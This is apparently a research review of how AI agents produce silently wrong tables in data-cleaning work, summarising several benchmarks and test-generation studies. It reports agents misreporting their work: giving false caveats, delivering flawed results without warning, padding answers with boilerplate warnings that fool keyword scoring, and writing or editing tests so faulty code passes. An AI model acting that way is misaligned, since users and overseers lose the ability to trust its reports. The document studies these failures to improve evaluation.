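For each task, the evaluators run between 10 and 50 hidden assertions on the agent's tables. These test for several of the errors described in earlier sections by checking whether the output has the right grain, whether formulas and unusual cases are correct, and whether a second run leaves the result unchanged. For the hardest tasks, a separate Python program recalculates the expected values. A task counts as solved only if every assertion passes.

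Snowflake ran each combination three times:

| Model | Agent framework | Average success | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | CoCo | 73.8% | 64.1% |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 69.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | CoCo | 64.1% | 55.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Codex | 60.5% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | CoCo | 56.6% | 40.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 56.6% | 40.8% |

These are a vendor's own measurements, and they favour its product for two of the three models. The product's lead with Opus 5 is about four tasks out of 103, and the undated announcement gives no margin of error. The last column is useful because one success doesn't guarantee that the agent will get the same task right again. Sonnet 5 solved 56.6% of the tasks on an average run but only 40.8% every time.

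A task counts as solved only if every assertion passes, so one small fault is enough to fail it. If a task has 30 assertions and each passes independently 99% of the time, the agent solves the task only 74% of the time (0.99^30). A failed task might have one wrong edge case or a completely wrong table. Snowflake doesn't report which assertions failed, so the results don't show how common grain errors were or how many scripts were unsafe to rerun.

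ADE-bench, a similar project supported by dbt Labs, compares tables with answer keys. Its developer, Stancil, reports in *Building a better data agent benchmark* that agents struggled most with faults visible only in the data, such as a bad value that breaks a join.

### SynthCorp and a shared mistake

*SynthCorp* (2026) provides results for a still newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The platform simulates a company's history, producing databases and documents together with a hidden log of every change. Three models answered 256 questions by writing database queries. In one condition they saw only the schema, and in another they could search all the files:

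| Model | Schema only | Access to all files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41.9% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.3% | 47.1% |

Much of the difference comes from business rules that aren't in the schema. In a simulated music shop, revenue excludes purchases by test accounts, but this rule appears only in a policy document. Opus 5.5 scored 15.5% on the shop's questions with the schema alone and 94.0% with the files. A query that includes the test purchases runs normally and returns a plausible revenue figure.

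When Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek had access to the files, more than half of their failures were format differences. The models had calculated the right values but made changes such as returning a name instead of an identifier or leaving out an extra column that was in the reference. If such answers counted as correct, Opus 5.5 would score 94% and DeepSeek 90%. Genuine errors made up 61% of Gemma's failures. Such errors included using an out-of-date table, filtering on the wrong dates, and applying one rule while missing a second in another document.

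As described, the grading rule also does not restrict extra rows. It requires only that each reference row have its own match in the output, so a result with every row duplicated would pass, although fan-out that inflated a sum would fail.

A faulty reference can hide an error, as in one question about the number of Bronze loyalty members on 21 August. Five days after that date, the simulated company reassigned some members to different tiers and overwrote the old values in its main table, though a separate table preserved the history. In all 12 of its runs, Opus 5.5 counted members by their current tier and got 880 instead of the correct 826.

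The first version of the reference answer was also 880, because the program that computed it read the same current table. Agents checking the reference found the mistake by consulting the simulation log. Without the log, the benchmark could have marked the wrong number as correct in all 12 runs.

This weakens *SynthCorp*'s argument that the 90% to 94% agreement between models and references confirms that the references are right. Agreement is some evidence, since two independent calculations rarely produce the same wrong number by chance. But language models also helped write the reference programs, and different models can make the same misreading. The log is better evidence because it records how the data came about, but most benchmarks and companies have no equivalent record.

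### From scores to silent errors

A low score combines several outcomes, only some of which are silent errors. The ELT-Bench audit makes it possible to separate them for the 100 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted:

| Outcome on the original benchmark | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Data loading failed | 4 |
| Agent stopped before creating the tables | 6 |
| All mismatches were the benchmark's fault | 12 |
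| At least one mismatch was the agent's fault | 69 |
| Passed | 9 |

The benchmark counts 91 tasks as failures, but at most 69 of them are silent errors by the agent. The number could be lower, because the audit may have counted some harmless differences as agent errors and didn't record whether the agent had warned the user. The audit of zero-scored DS-STAR runs, by contrast, counted silent errors directly. The nine tasks that passed could also contain errors that match a mistake in the reference.

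A higher score does not necessarily mean that the delivered results are more reliable. In the Data Agent Benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended 63.4% of its runs without giving an answer, mostly after receiving a large query result. A user would notice these failures. The model answered in about 37% of its runs and was right in about 9% of all runs, so roughly three quarters of the answers it gave were wrong. GPT-5.2 scored almost three times as high, at 25%, but it almost always gave an answer, so about three quarters of its answers were wrong too. This calculation is rough because the researchers averaged the scores over datasets and the missing answers over runs.

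For someone deciding whether to trust a delivered table, the relevant figure is

wrong results delivered without a warning / all results delivered without a warning

None of these benchmarks reports how often agents produce format-valid but semantically wrong outputs. To measure this, evaluators would have to count crashes and missing outputs separately, check the failures for faulty reference answers, and record what the agent told the user. Even then, the figure would apply only to similar tasks. ELT-Bench is weighted toward complicated queries, and the Data Agent Benchmark contains deliberately broken keys and values hidden in text, so an agent that fails most of their tasks may still correctly complete a simpler one, such as adding regions to a shop's orders.

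## Whether agents notice and report problems in the data

An error is silent only if the agent delivers the table without a warning. Suppose the agent leaves out 40 of the shop's 1,000 orders, worth 3,200 in total, because they have no matching customer. It can deliver the total of 46,800 without comment, or add that 40 orders worth 3,200 are missing because the customers table doesn't cover them. The second version contains a caveat, a statement by the agent that its output rests on a doubtful assumption or incomplete data. The total is still wrong, but the user now knows that, and knows the size of the error and where to look.

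The agent has to find the unmatched orders to write that caveat unprompted. Finding them, handling them well when the prompt mentions them, and telling the user about them are different abilities. An agent may find the orders and drop them without telling the user, or it may warn about missing customers and still count other orders twice.

A caveat can also be false. Dutta and Moharir describe an agent explaining that trial accounts are excluded when the query it ran includes them. An agent that notices a problem may still not fix it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compares agents that noticed their first mistake with agents that didn't. In software engineering, 76% of both groups recovered. In computer use, 18% of those that noticed recovered, compared with 16% of those that didn't. These tasks are not data preparation, and a language model judged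 which agents had noticed.

### DiscRun-Bench

Chen and Arifuzzaman built DiscRun-Bench to measure these abilities separately. They describe it in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, an undated paper that refers to a May 2026 model release. The benchmark has ten task families, each with its own data, such as river flows, business loans, food inspections and online sales. Variants within a family share data and hazards but differ in their prompts. Ten of the 33 variants give no hint, and most of the others direct the agent towards a particular hazard.

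The amount of documentation also varies, across three levels. At the lowest level, the agent gets the raw files and a general request to clean them for analysis. At the middle level, it gets a prompt written for the task. At the highest level, it gets the same prompt plus notes on the dataset, format specifications and lists of codes.

The benchmark has 13 failure codes. Some describe the agent's own failures, such as inventing rows or refusing the task. These eight describe hazards in the data:

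| Code | Hazard | Example of affected data |
|---|---|---|
| F-DI-01 | a source silently dropped | loan registry |
| F-DI-04 | partial coverage not declared | food inspections |
| F-DI-05 | disagreement between sources not declared | two collections of country statistics |
| F-FP-01 | units not converted | climate records |
| F-FP-02 | documentation that doesn't match the file's format | river flows |
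| F-FP-04 | summary information reshaped wrongly | climate records |
| F-LR-01 | a value that uses information from a later date | economic series |
| F-LR-02 | a list limited to members that survived | S&P 500 companies |

In the S&P 500 file, for example, each row has a date and one long cell with all the companies' ticker symbols, separated by commas. An agent that extracted only the first symbol would deliver monthly returns for one stock instead of the index, and the error could stay hidden because the table would look normal.

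A program compares the delivered data with known values. Separately, it looks for signs that the agent reported each hazard, mainly by searching the agent's text for keywords. A run passes if the data are correct and the agent stated the required caveats. If only one of these is true, the result is partial. The caveat rate is the share of hazards that the agent reported, counting only the required hazards in runs with a hint and all the hazards in the data in runs without one.

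### Results by model

On the 23 variants with hints, the pass rates were:

| Model | Task prompt | Task prompt and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from one run per variant, so Sonnet's fall from 70% to 57% is a difference of three runs. In one case with no hint, Sonnet merged two collections of country statistics correctly without documentation, but ran out of steps and submitted an invalid answer when given documentation. On the food inspections, Sonnet failed without documentation and passed with it, although a badly packaged submission partly caused the failure. GPT-4o-mini repeated terms from the food inspection documents in its explanation without following them in its code, so someone using a keyword search could mistake the repetition for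 understanding.

Sonnet passed 70% of the tasks with hints and seven of the ten tasks that had the same kind of prompt but no hint. These results don't support Chen and Arifuzzaman's claim that its pass rate was well above its rate without hints. Hints did help in individual cases. On the loan registry, Sonnet got a partial result in 19 steps without a hint, but passed two hinted variants in 11 and 16 steps.

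The type of hazard mattered more. Sonnet reported the unit problem in all 19 runs that had one, and Haiku in 18 of 19. But Sonnet missed the mismatch between documentation and file format in 18 of 19 runs, and Haiku in all 18. An average caveat rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether an agent will report a particular problem.

The two weakest models, Flash-Lite and Haiku, rarely got far enough to show whether they had noticed problems in the data. At least 96% of Flash-Lite's submissions on hinted tasks were invalid, and it typically gave up after two or three steps. In 22 of 147 runs, Haiku wrapped an otherwise acceptable answer in an extra layer of formatting, and the benchmark rejected it.

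### Planning before running the code

Chen and Arifuzzaman then tested whether a change in procedure would make Haiku report more. Their procedure, PRVR, has four stages:

- **Plan:** the model reads the task and writes down the goals, the likely input files and the topics that the answer should cover.
- **Run:** the usual agent does the work with this plan in its instructions, but may depart from it if the data contradict it.
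- **Verify:** the model reviews the answer, and a fixed program checks the format of each file. If the program finds a fault, the answer fails even if the model approves it.
- **Resolve:** the agent tries again with corrections, or refers the task to a person.

They ran 39 combinations of variant and prompt level three times each, with and without the procedure:

| Agent | Mean score | Caveat rate | Passed | Tokens per task |
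|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 0.71 | 0.74 | 46% | 0.32 million |
| Haiku 4.5 with PRVR | 0.90 | 0.90 | 62% | 0.37 million |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.82 | 0.85 | 67% | 0.50 million |

The score rose by about 25%. Haiku with PRVR also scored higher than Sonnet alone, at about a quarter of the list price, although Sonnet fully passed slightly more tasks.

Of the net 0.181 increase in score, they attribute 0.103 to the plan, 0.087 to a more tolerant reading of submissions and 0.011, or 6%, to the retry after self-critique. Cases that got worse lowered the score by 0.019. The split between the plan and the tolerant reading is uncertain. When they applied the tolerant reading to Haiku's original answers, the score rose from 0.71 to between 0.74 and 0.84. The range is wide because they could not rescore most of the rejected answers, which had been too large to keep. The tolerant reading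 alone could therefore explain 14% to 71% of the improvement.

### Unable to notice, or not asked

Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure in data preparation is "substantially an elicitation problem rather than only a capability problem". Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has. Their best evidence is that Haiku, with the same tools and no hint in both cases, reported 57% of the hazards alone and 74% with PRVR. A general plan like PRVR would hardly have helped if Haiku had been unable to recognise the extra hazards.

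But the experiment compared the bare agent with the whole procedure, not with a plan that omits any question about hazards, so Haiku may have reported more because planning made it work more carefully. Some of the rise in the caveat rate may also come from repaired submissions, since a rejected answer can contain a good caveat. The reported significance (p = 0.0002) probably overstates the certainty, because the 39 combinations draw on only ten families and share data. With PRVR, Haiku still missed about a quarter of the hazards that the prompt didn't name, and Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from PRVR.

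No DiscRun-Bench results on newer models appear to exist, but Kothari (2026), in *ArrivalBench*, ran a related test on several. Agents wrote scripts for 40 tasks in which data arrive in batches. Kothari then ran each script on batches that came late, twice, out of order or after a crash, and compared the final table with one calculated from the complete data. Some agents received an extra paragraph warning that such things may happen. The table gives the share of scripts that produced a wrong table without an error, among those that had passed an ordinary test:

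| Model | No warning | Warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 35.1% |

The warning was enough for the two strongest models, though with 40 tasks their true failure rate could still be as high as 7.5%. Haiku often failed even with the warning, which suggests a lack of ability. Sonnet 5 was in between. The warning led it to add rules against duplicate keys, which stopped the script when a duplicate arrived. Its crash rate rose from 9% to 37%, and its overall failure rate, counting crashes and wrong tables, fell only from 51% to 44%. Like a caveat, a crash reveals the fault but doesn't produce a correct table.

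The warning names the hazards, so these results show how well agents handle problems they have been told about. They don't show that Opus 5 would list late or duplicate data if asked only what could go wrong.

A hint that covers only part of a problem may not help. Another version of the prompt included an instruction to insert an event only if it was "not already present". Sonnet 5 compared new events with the stored ones but didn't look for duplicates within a batch. In one example, the missed duplicates raised revenue from 425 to 675. Sonnet 5's silent failure rate was 54.4%, not clearly different from its rate without any hint. The same prompt reduced the rate to 0% for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5.

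Sometimes an agent can't notice a problem because it can't see the evidence. In *SARC-DQ* (2026), agents placed orders using prices that were sometimes corrupted, without seeing the metadata that would have revealed the fault. In 60% of the episodes with a corrupted price, they placed a materially wrong order, and a frontier model was no more likely to report the problem than a small one. Asking an agent to report problems or using a better model doesn't provide the missing evidence. The shop's agent has the same limitation if no file shows that D17 and C17 belong to different companies.

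In other cases, the data contain evidence of the problem and the agent ignores it. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked for India's current population and a tool returned data from the 2011 census, with the year included. Two of five agents read the year and gave the latest figure, while the other three presented the old one as current. For such errors, a prompt to check dates seems more promising.

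### Keyword scoring and boilerplate warnings

A keyword search can't distinguish a real finding from a routine disclaimer. An agent that ends every answer with "Coverage may be partial, sources may disagree and some records may be missing" might get credit for several hazards without opening a file. Every DiscRun-Bench family contains at least one real hazard, and the caveat rate has no penalty for false warnings, so an agent that warns about everything would do well. The planning and review prompts also share some vocabulary with a minority of the families. When Chen and Arifuzzaman left those families out, the caveat rate still rose by at least 0.125, so shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain most of the gain, though vaguer warnings still might.

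In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% with nothing wrong. If the same rates held for delivered tables and 10 of every 100 were faulty, the agents would flag about six of the faulty tables and 24 of the sound ones. Only about one in five warnings would be correct, so users might soon stop reading the warnings.

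A better test would pair each faulty dataset with a repaired copy and not count warnings that the agent gives on both. It could also require details that the agent could only get by inspecting the data. For example, a user can check and act on a warning such as "Forty orders, all with customer numbers starting with D, have no match."

If a scheduled program loads the table, people may never see a caveat that appears only in the agent's message. The shop could ask for a column that marks unmatched orders, or for a file that lists them. DiscRun-Bench has a separate code for caveats that the agent gives only in prose when the task asks for them in a structured field.

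### Developers' own measurements

Developers have begun to measure whether models report their own mistakes, though mainly in programming. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it said the model was about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also reports that it was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported.

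These are a company's claims about its own product, and newer Claude models have since appeared. The claims also concern a different task from data cleaning. A model can often find a bug by rereading its code, but code that drops 40 orders may look correct until somebody counts the orders. No developer appears to have published a comparable figure for data cleaning.

### Ambiguous instructions

An instruction can also be ambiguous in a way that inspecting the data won't resolve. For example, it may not say whether the shop wants each customer's current region or their region on the day of the order. The agent can ask the user, or it can choose an interpretation and tell the user which one it chose.

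Stoisser and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with Ambig-DS, two sets of tasks in which agents build predictive models. In the set of 51 tasks, the instructions don't make clear which column to predict. For example, a task about bicycle rentals originally asked the agent to predict the column "count". The ambiguous version renames this column val_1, adds a decoy called val_2, and asks the agent to predict the "value". The decoy contains the same numbers in a different order. In most tasks, the decoy is about as easy to predict as the original column.

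The agents worked on the original task, on the ambiguous version, and on the ambiguous version with permission to ask one question. Another language model answered truthfully from a record of the intended task:

| Model | Wrong column, no question | Wrong column, question allowed | Score, original task | Score, no question | Score, question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
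| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Picking one of the two columns at random would be wrong half the time, so error rates of 39% to 63% are about what guessing would produce. The agents' fault was that they guessed without inviting a correction. Asking a question recovered between 60% and 89% of the lost score. That is probably close to the most a single question can recover, because a real user may be slow to reply or may not know the answer.

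The agents often noticed the ambiguity without reporting it to the user, which is some evidence that the problem is one of elicitation. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity in its reasoning or code in 64% of runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 30%. Yet the final answer invited the user to change the choice in none of Gemini's runs and 4% of GPT-5.4's. However, 75% of Gemini's final answers named the column it had chosen, so an attentive user could have caught the mistake.

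The other set, with 61 tasks, leaves out how the evaluators will measure success, for example whether they want probabilities or yes-or-no answers. None of the five models explicitly acknowledged that this was missing, and only Gemini 3 Flash hinted at it, in 9% of its runs. The shop's question about regions resembles these tasks because the customers table has only one region column, so the code runs without the agent ever having to choose.

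### When to ask

Frequent questions annoy users, and each one stops work that could have run overnight. When the prompt simply allowed questions, the models in Ambig-DS asked them on at least 94% of the tasks with an ambiguous column, but also on 51% to 100% of the clear tasks. Most of the needless questions were about style, things already in the prompt, or modelling advice.

A stricter prompt told the agents to ask only if they couldn't find the answer in the prompt and data, and warned that needless questions would count against them. Gemini 3.1 Pro then asked on 94% of the tasks with an ambiguous column and none of the clear ones. Gemini 3 Flash asked on 96% of the ambiguous tasks and 2% of the clear ones, and GPT-5.4 on only 33% and 4%. When the measure of success was missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 70% of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash on 16%, and the other three on 5% or fewer.

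Stoisser and colleagues conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask. This conclusion fits the tasks with a missing measure of success, but it is too strong for the tasks with ambiguous columns, where two models came close to asking exactly when they should. Changing only the prompt changed the results a great deal, so a team should test its own wording on some clear requests as well as ambiguous ones.

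Work outside data cleaning also suggests that asking for clarification is worthwhile and that training can improve it. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an incomplete goal would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points, based on matched tasks with full instructions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification. The agent asked in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of all cases.

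If nobody is available to answer, the agent can state its assumption and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a paper on research agents, distinguishes this from asking and from showing no sign of having noticed the problem. The shop's agent could write that it used each customer's current region, which affects 25 orders from customers who have moved. If the shop meant the region on the day of the order, those 25 regions may be wrong, but the shop knows which rows to change.

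## Tests written by language models

Teams often have an agent write tests and revise its code until they pass, to catch problems the agent hasn't noticed. But writing a test requires deciding what the right result is. If one agent writes the plan, the code and the tests, it can base all three on the same misreading of the instruction, and a pass then shows only that the three agree.

### A test that repeats the wrong join

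Suppose the shop asks again for its 1,000 orders with each customer's region attached. The agent plans to "match orders with customers", takes this to mean an inner join, and writes this function and test:

```python
def add_region(orders, customers):
    return orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id")

def test_add_region():
    result = add_region(orders, customers)
    expected = orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id")
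    assert len(result) == len(expected)
```

Forty orders have no matching customer, so the function's join drops them and returns 960 rows. The test computes its expected count with the same join, so it also gets 960 and passes.

The misreading can be harder to see. If the test uses three made-up orders whose customers are all in the customers table, an inner join and a left join both return three rows, so the test passes with either. If the agent adds a fourth order from a customer who isn't in the table and asserts that the result has three rows, the test accepts the inner join and rejects the left join, which is correct because the shop asked for every order. To expose the error, the test needs that fourth order and an expected count of four.

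*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general case, in which an agent interprets the specification and derives both the program and the tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the program can pass the tests even though both deviate from the specification. Generating the program and tests again may not help. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined faulty programs that language models had written separately and found that many had the same underlying fault, even when they failed on different inputs.

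A wrong test can also prevent a model from repairing a program correctly. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that models from 2024 struggled to improve their solutions to basic problems by debugging with tests they had written, because some of those tests had the wrong expected results.

### Writing tests after seeing the code

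Two studies of ordinary programming measured how much faulty code affects the tests that a model writes for it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write programs, kept the programs that ran but gave wrong output, and asked for tests. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests that it wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, detected about 14%. Prompting the model to reason step by step or to verify the tests didn't close the gap when it could see the code. Differences in coverage didn't explain the gap either, since the tests usually executed more than 95% of the program's lines. Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to find.

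Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, used 318 Java methods with real bugs and compared the tests that 11 models wrote from different inputs:

| What the model saw | Tests that asserted the bug | Tests that found the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected code | 16 | 304 |
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 |
| Buggy code and a written description | 146 | 122 |
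| The written description alone | 113 | 187 |

These are averages per model. The model wrote the description itself from the buggy code, with instructions to state what the method was meant to do. The description helped much more when the model saw it instead of the code than when it saw both. But the descriptions were not fully independent of the code. When the researchers inspected descriptions that two of the models wrote with a more elaborate prompt, 15% and 21% still contained the original bug. Only about 4% of the tests that the models wrote from buggy code asserted the bug. Most of the others passed on both the buggy and the corrected version, so they did not detect the bug.

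### Thirty DataFrame tasks

In *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* (October 2026), Liu, Yang and colleagues looked for the same problem in data transformations. They used TPC-DS, a standard set of analytical queries on a simulated retailer's data warehouse. They kept the 30 query variants that met their technical conditions and rewrote each as a prompt that described the tables, joins, filters and calculations without showing the SQL. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a plan, a program and a set of tests for each task. The programs used DataFrames, tables that Python code can process, in the data-processing system Spark.

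There were three conditions:

- **One pass:** the model wrote everything once.
- **Test-guided:** the model also received the test failures and could revise the program up to twice. It could make only technical changes to the tests, such as correcting an import or the test data.
- **Audit-guided:** the model listed the requirements in the prompt, checked the plan, code and tests against the list, and could revise all three up to twice.

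The researchers compared each program's output with the output of the original query, which the model never saw. They also scored the code and tests against 334 requirements.

| Result | One pass | Test-guided | Audit-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which all tests passed | 22 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Outputs that matched the reference | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Average score of the code | 77% | 79% | 81% |
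| Average score of the tests | 81% | 85% | 88% |

Every test suite that passed was therefore a false pass. Revision mostly changed whether the tests passed rather than whether the code met the requirements. Test-guided revision raised the code's score on one task, where the original program had crashed, and the audit raised it on three. Self-critique had an about equally limited effect in DiscRun-Bench. One audit-guided program passed all its tests but failed to run on the full database.

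### Controls and repeated references

A result of zero in 90 attempts could mean that the comparison rejects everything, so Liu and colleagues tested it on 57 outputs whose correct verdict they knew. It accepted 33 unchanged reference outputs and three copies with the rows in a different order. It rejected all 21 damaged copies, in which the researchers had renamed or reordered columns, deleted or duplicated rows, changed a number or its precision, or inserted a missing value.

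The references could also have been wrong. Rerunning the original SQL reproduced 28 of the 30. Of the other two, one had 53 rows in storage but 2,513 when rerun, and the other had different columns. Excluding those two tasks, 77 suites passed across the three conditions, and all 77 outputs still differed from the reference. A storage error is therefore an unlikely explanation. There could still be a mistake in the SQL or in its translation into a prompt, because rerunning the SQL would repeat any mistake in it and doesn't check the prompt.

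### Contract mismatches and wrong data

The comparison required exactly the same column names, types and column order as the reference. In the audit-guided condition, the main reasons for failure were these:

| Main reason | Outputs | Could the model infer the requirement from the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Column name | 15 | no |
| Numeric precision | 3 | no |
| Wrong set or structure of columns | 4 | yes |
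| Number of rows | 3 | yes |
| Values | 3 | yes |
| Column order | 1 | yes |
| Program didn't run | 1 | not applicable |

In 18 of the 30 failures, therefore, some of the requirements on the output were hidden from the model. In one task, the reference had a column called `sum(sales)`, the name Spark generates if a query doesn't supply one. The model called it `total_sales`. Most users would prefer the model's name, and no agent could have guessed `sum(sales)` from the prompt. If names and precision had been the only faults in those 18 outputs, the zero would mainly reflect how strict the comparison was.

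The researchers renamed the columns by position, converted the numbers to a common type and sorted the rows. Two of the 30 outputs then matched. A third appeared to match, but its program had returned 94 rows when rerun instead of the original 100, so they attributed the match to the rerun. The other 27 still failed, so at least 15 of the 18 outputs with a hidden naming or precision mismatch also had another difference.

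A fairer result for the audit-guided condition is thus two matches in 30, which is still very low. One program produced no table, and the 27 tables that didn't match may not all contain wrong data. Two tasks had references that nobody could reproduce. Renaming columns by position can't help if they are in a different order. The three outputs with the wrong precision still had different values after conversion, which could come from rounding or from a wrong formula. The study gives no separate count of tables whose data were wrong.

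Some of the programs were clearly wrong. One used an item's list price where the task called for the total list price of the order line, yet it passed all ten of its tests. The researchers also generated new solutions for ten tasks. One of these had the wrong grain because it combined the results for several call centers into a single row. In another, the audit-guided revision made the code worse by replacing an outer join with an inner join, yet all 21 tests passed.

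In another example, the model added up line totals instead of unit prices, which made monthly sales about 50 times the reference value. But a sum of unit prices ignores how many items each customer bought, so the model's figure may have been the more sensible one unless the prompt specified the unit price column.

### How the tests missed the faults

Liu and colleagues examined each requirement that the code violated in a run whose tests had passed:

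| Why no test failed | One pass | Audit-guided |
|---|---|---|
| The plan included the requirement, but no test did | 13 | 17 |
| Neither the plan nor a test included it | 6 | 7 |
| A test covered only part of it | 10 | 13 |
| A test took the expected columns from the program's own output format | 9 | 11 |
| The test data gave the same result with right and wrong logic | 0 | 3 |
| A test repeated the wrong logic | 1 | 1 |
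| Total | 39 | 52 |

Tests that copied the code's mistake, like the one with the inner join, were rare. Missing and weak tests were far more common. This fits the findings of *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, of which 38 reported weak or missing assertions and only 11 reported assertions that were too strict.

The breakdown also suggests that a shared misreading explains only some of the failures. It fits the seven requirements that were missing from the plan and tests and violated in the code. Where the plan included a requirement but the code violated it, the error was apparently an ordinary coding mistake that the tests didn't cover, rather than a misreading of the task. These classifications are tentative because the researchers assigned them independently but didn't keep their original labels, so nobody can calculate how often they agreed.

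When the researchers generated new solutions for the ten tasks under all three conditions, 25 of the 30 runs passed their tests and none matched the reference. The researchers had picked these tasks after seeing the first results, so the new runs show that the failures recur but not how common they are. The main experiment used only one model, one database and one attempt per task, and it does not appear to have been repeated with a newer model.

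### Planted faults in a football pipeline

In May 2026, Gargouri and Reza reported a more encouraging result in *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance*. They built a data pipeline for a season of English football, planted 16 faults in the data, and compared three test suites: a weak handwritten one, a larger handwritten one, and the weak one with rules added by GPT-4.1-mini.

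| Planted faults | Weak manual suite | Expanded manual suite | Weak suite with model-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or repeated identifiers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing names, invalid match statuses and similar | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mixed faults across several tables | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Total | 7 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

The model's rules did as well as the larger manual suite and took about 11 seconds to generate. Of its 25 tests, nine were useful, four duplicated existing tests, and 12 ran but did not improve detection.

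This is consistent with the DataFrame study, because the two tested different things. Writing a rule that every team must have a name takes little knowledge of what the user wanted, and the rule can be right even if the code that produced the table is wrong. The DataFrame tests had to check whether the program followed a particular instruction. Gargouri and Reza planted no faults in relationships between tables or in aggregated results, so their trial doesn't show whether the model's rules would catch a wrong join or a wrong grain.

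The weak suite missed all six planted faults, which is good evidence that it needed more tests. A perfect score is harder to interpret. Even if the 16 faults were a random sample of everything that could go wrong, a suite that catches only 83% of faults would catch all 16 about one time in 20 (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). But the researchers chose the faults, and they acknowledge that they judged the tests against the same batches of faults used in generating those tests.

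The trial's finished tables were also small, with 20, 100 and 100 rows. Ten further trials with the same 16 faults gave the same totals, which shows that the result is stable but not that it extends to other faults. The researchers did not report how often the rules would reject valid new data, which matters because a suite that rejects every table would also score 16 out of 16.

*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) used a larger design that accounts for false alarms. It has 60 programs that use data from five datasets, with 25 error cases per dataset. A good test should reject a batch of data only if the program that uses it would crash or return a wrong result. For instance, a program that emails customers with completed bookings needs addresses for those customers but not for the others. The system reads the program to find such assumptions, and its F1 was more than 26 points above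 those of the systems it was compared with. This method can help a data-cleaning team if other people wrote the program that uses the cleaned data, because a program written by the cleaning agent may contain the agent's misreading too.

### Expected results from another source

A test is informative if it would probably fail when the program is wrong and pass when it is right. If the expected result comes from the program itself, the test passes either way. Common ways of scoring tests don't detect this problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expectation can pass on faulty code and still cover it, so the test scores well on measures based on passing and coverage.

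Liu and colleagues recommend deriving the assertions from the task before anyone looks at the program, linking each one to a requirement, and keeping them fixed while the agent revises the code. For the shop, "one row per order" becomes an assertion that all 1,000 order_ids are present. If the agent can edit that assertion after a failure, it can change 1,000 to 960 to make the test pass.

Having a second agent write the tests gives some independence. Sion and April tried this with three small web services, each with a precise specification. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a correct program in all 15 runs, so no shared misreading occurred, and the researchers measured the tests on 46 planted faults instead:

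| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected, average |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, in the conversation in which it wrote the program | 85% |
| Sonnet 5.5, in a new conversation | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, in a new conversation | 85% |

Starting a new conversation helped more than switching to a different company's model, though a comparison of one pair of models is not conclusive. The two Sonnet conditions differed on only 12 of the 46 faults. Some ambiguities that the researchers had deliberately left in a specification were also mentioned in the new conversation, but never in the original one. The drawback was that the new tests raised false alarms. Fewer than 1% of them were wrong, but the suite still blocked a correct program in eight of 15 runs, even after the researchers corrected a fault in their own test runner.

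A second agent can't supply a rule that is missing from the instruction, but facts from outside the project sometimes can. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents wrote a version of make, a tool that builds software. The program passed all the agents' tests, but when the researchers tried it on real software, they found that it could initially build little beyond a simple C program. Similarly, a shop could run the agent's code on last year's orders and compare the result with revenue figures its accountant has already confirmed.

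### Data that separate right from wrong

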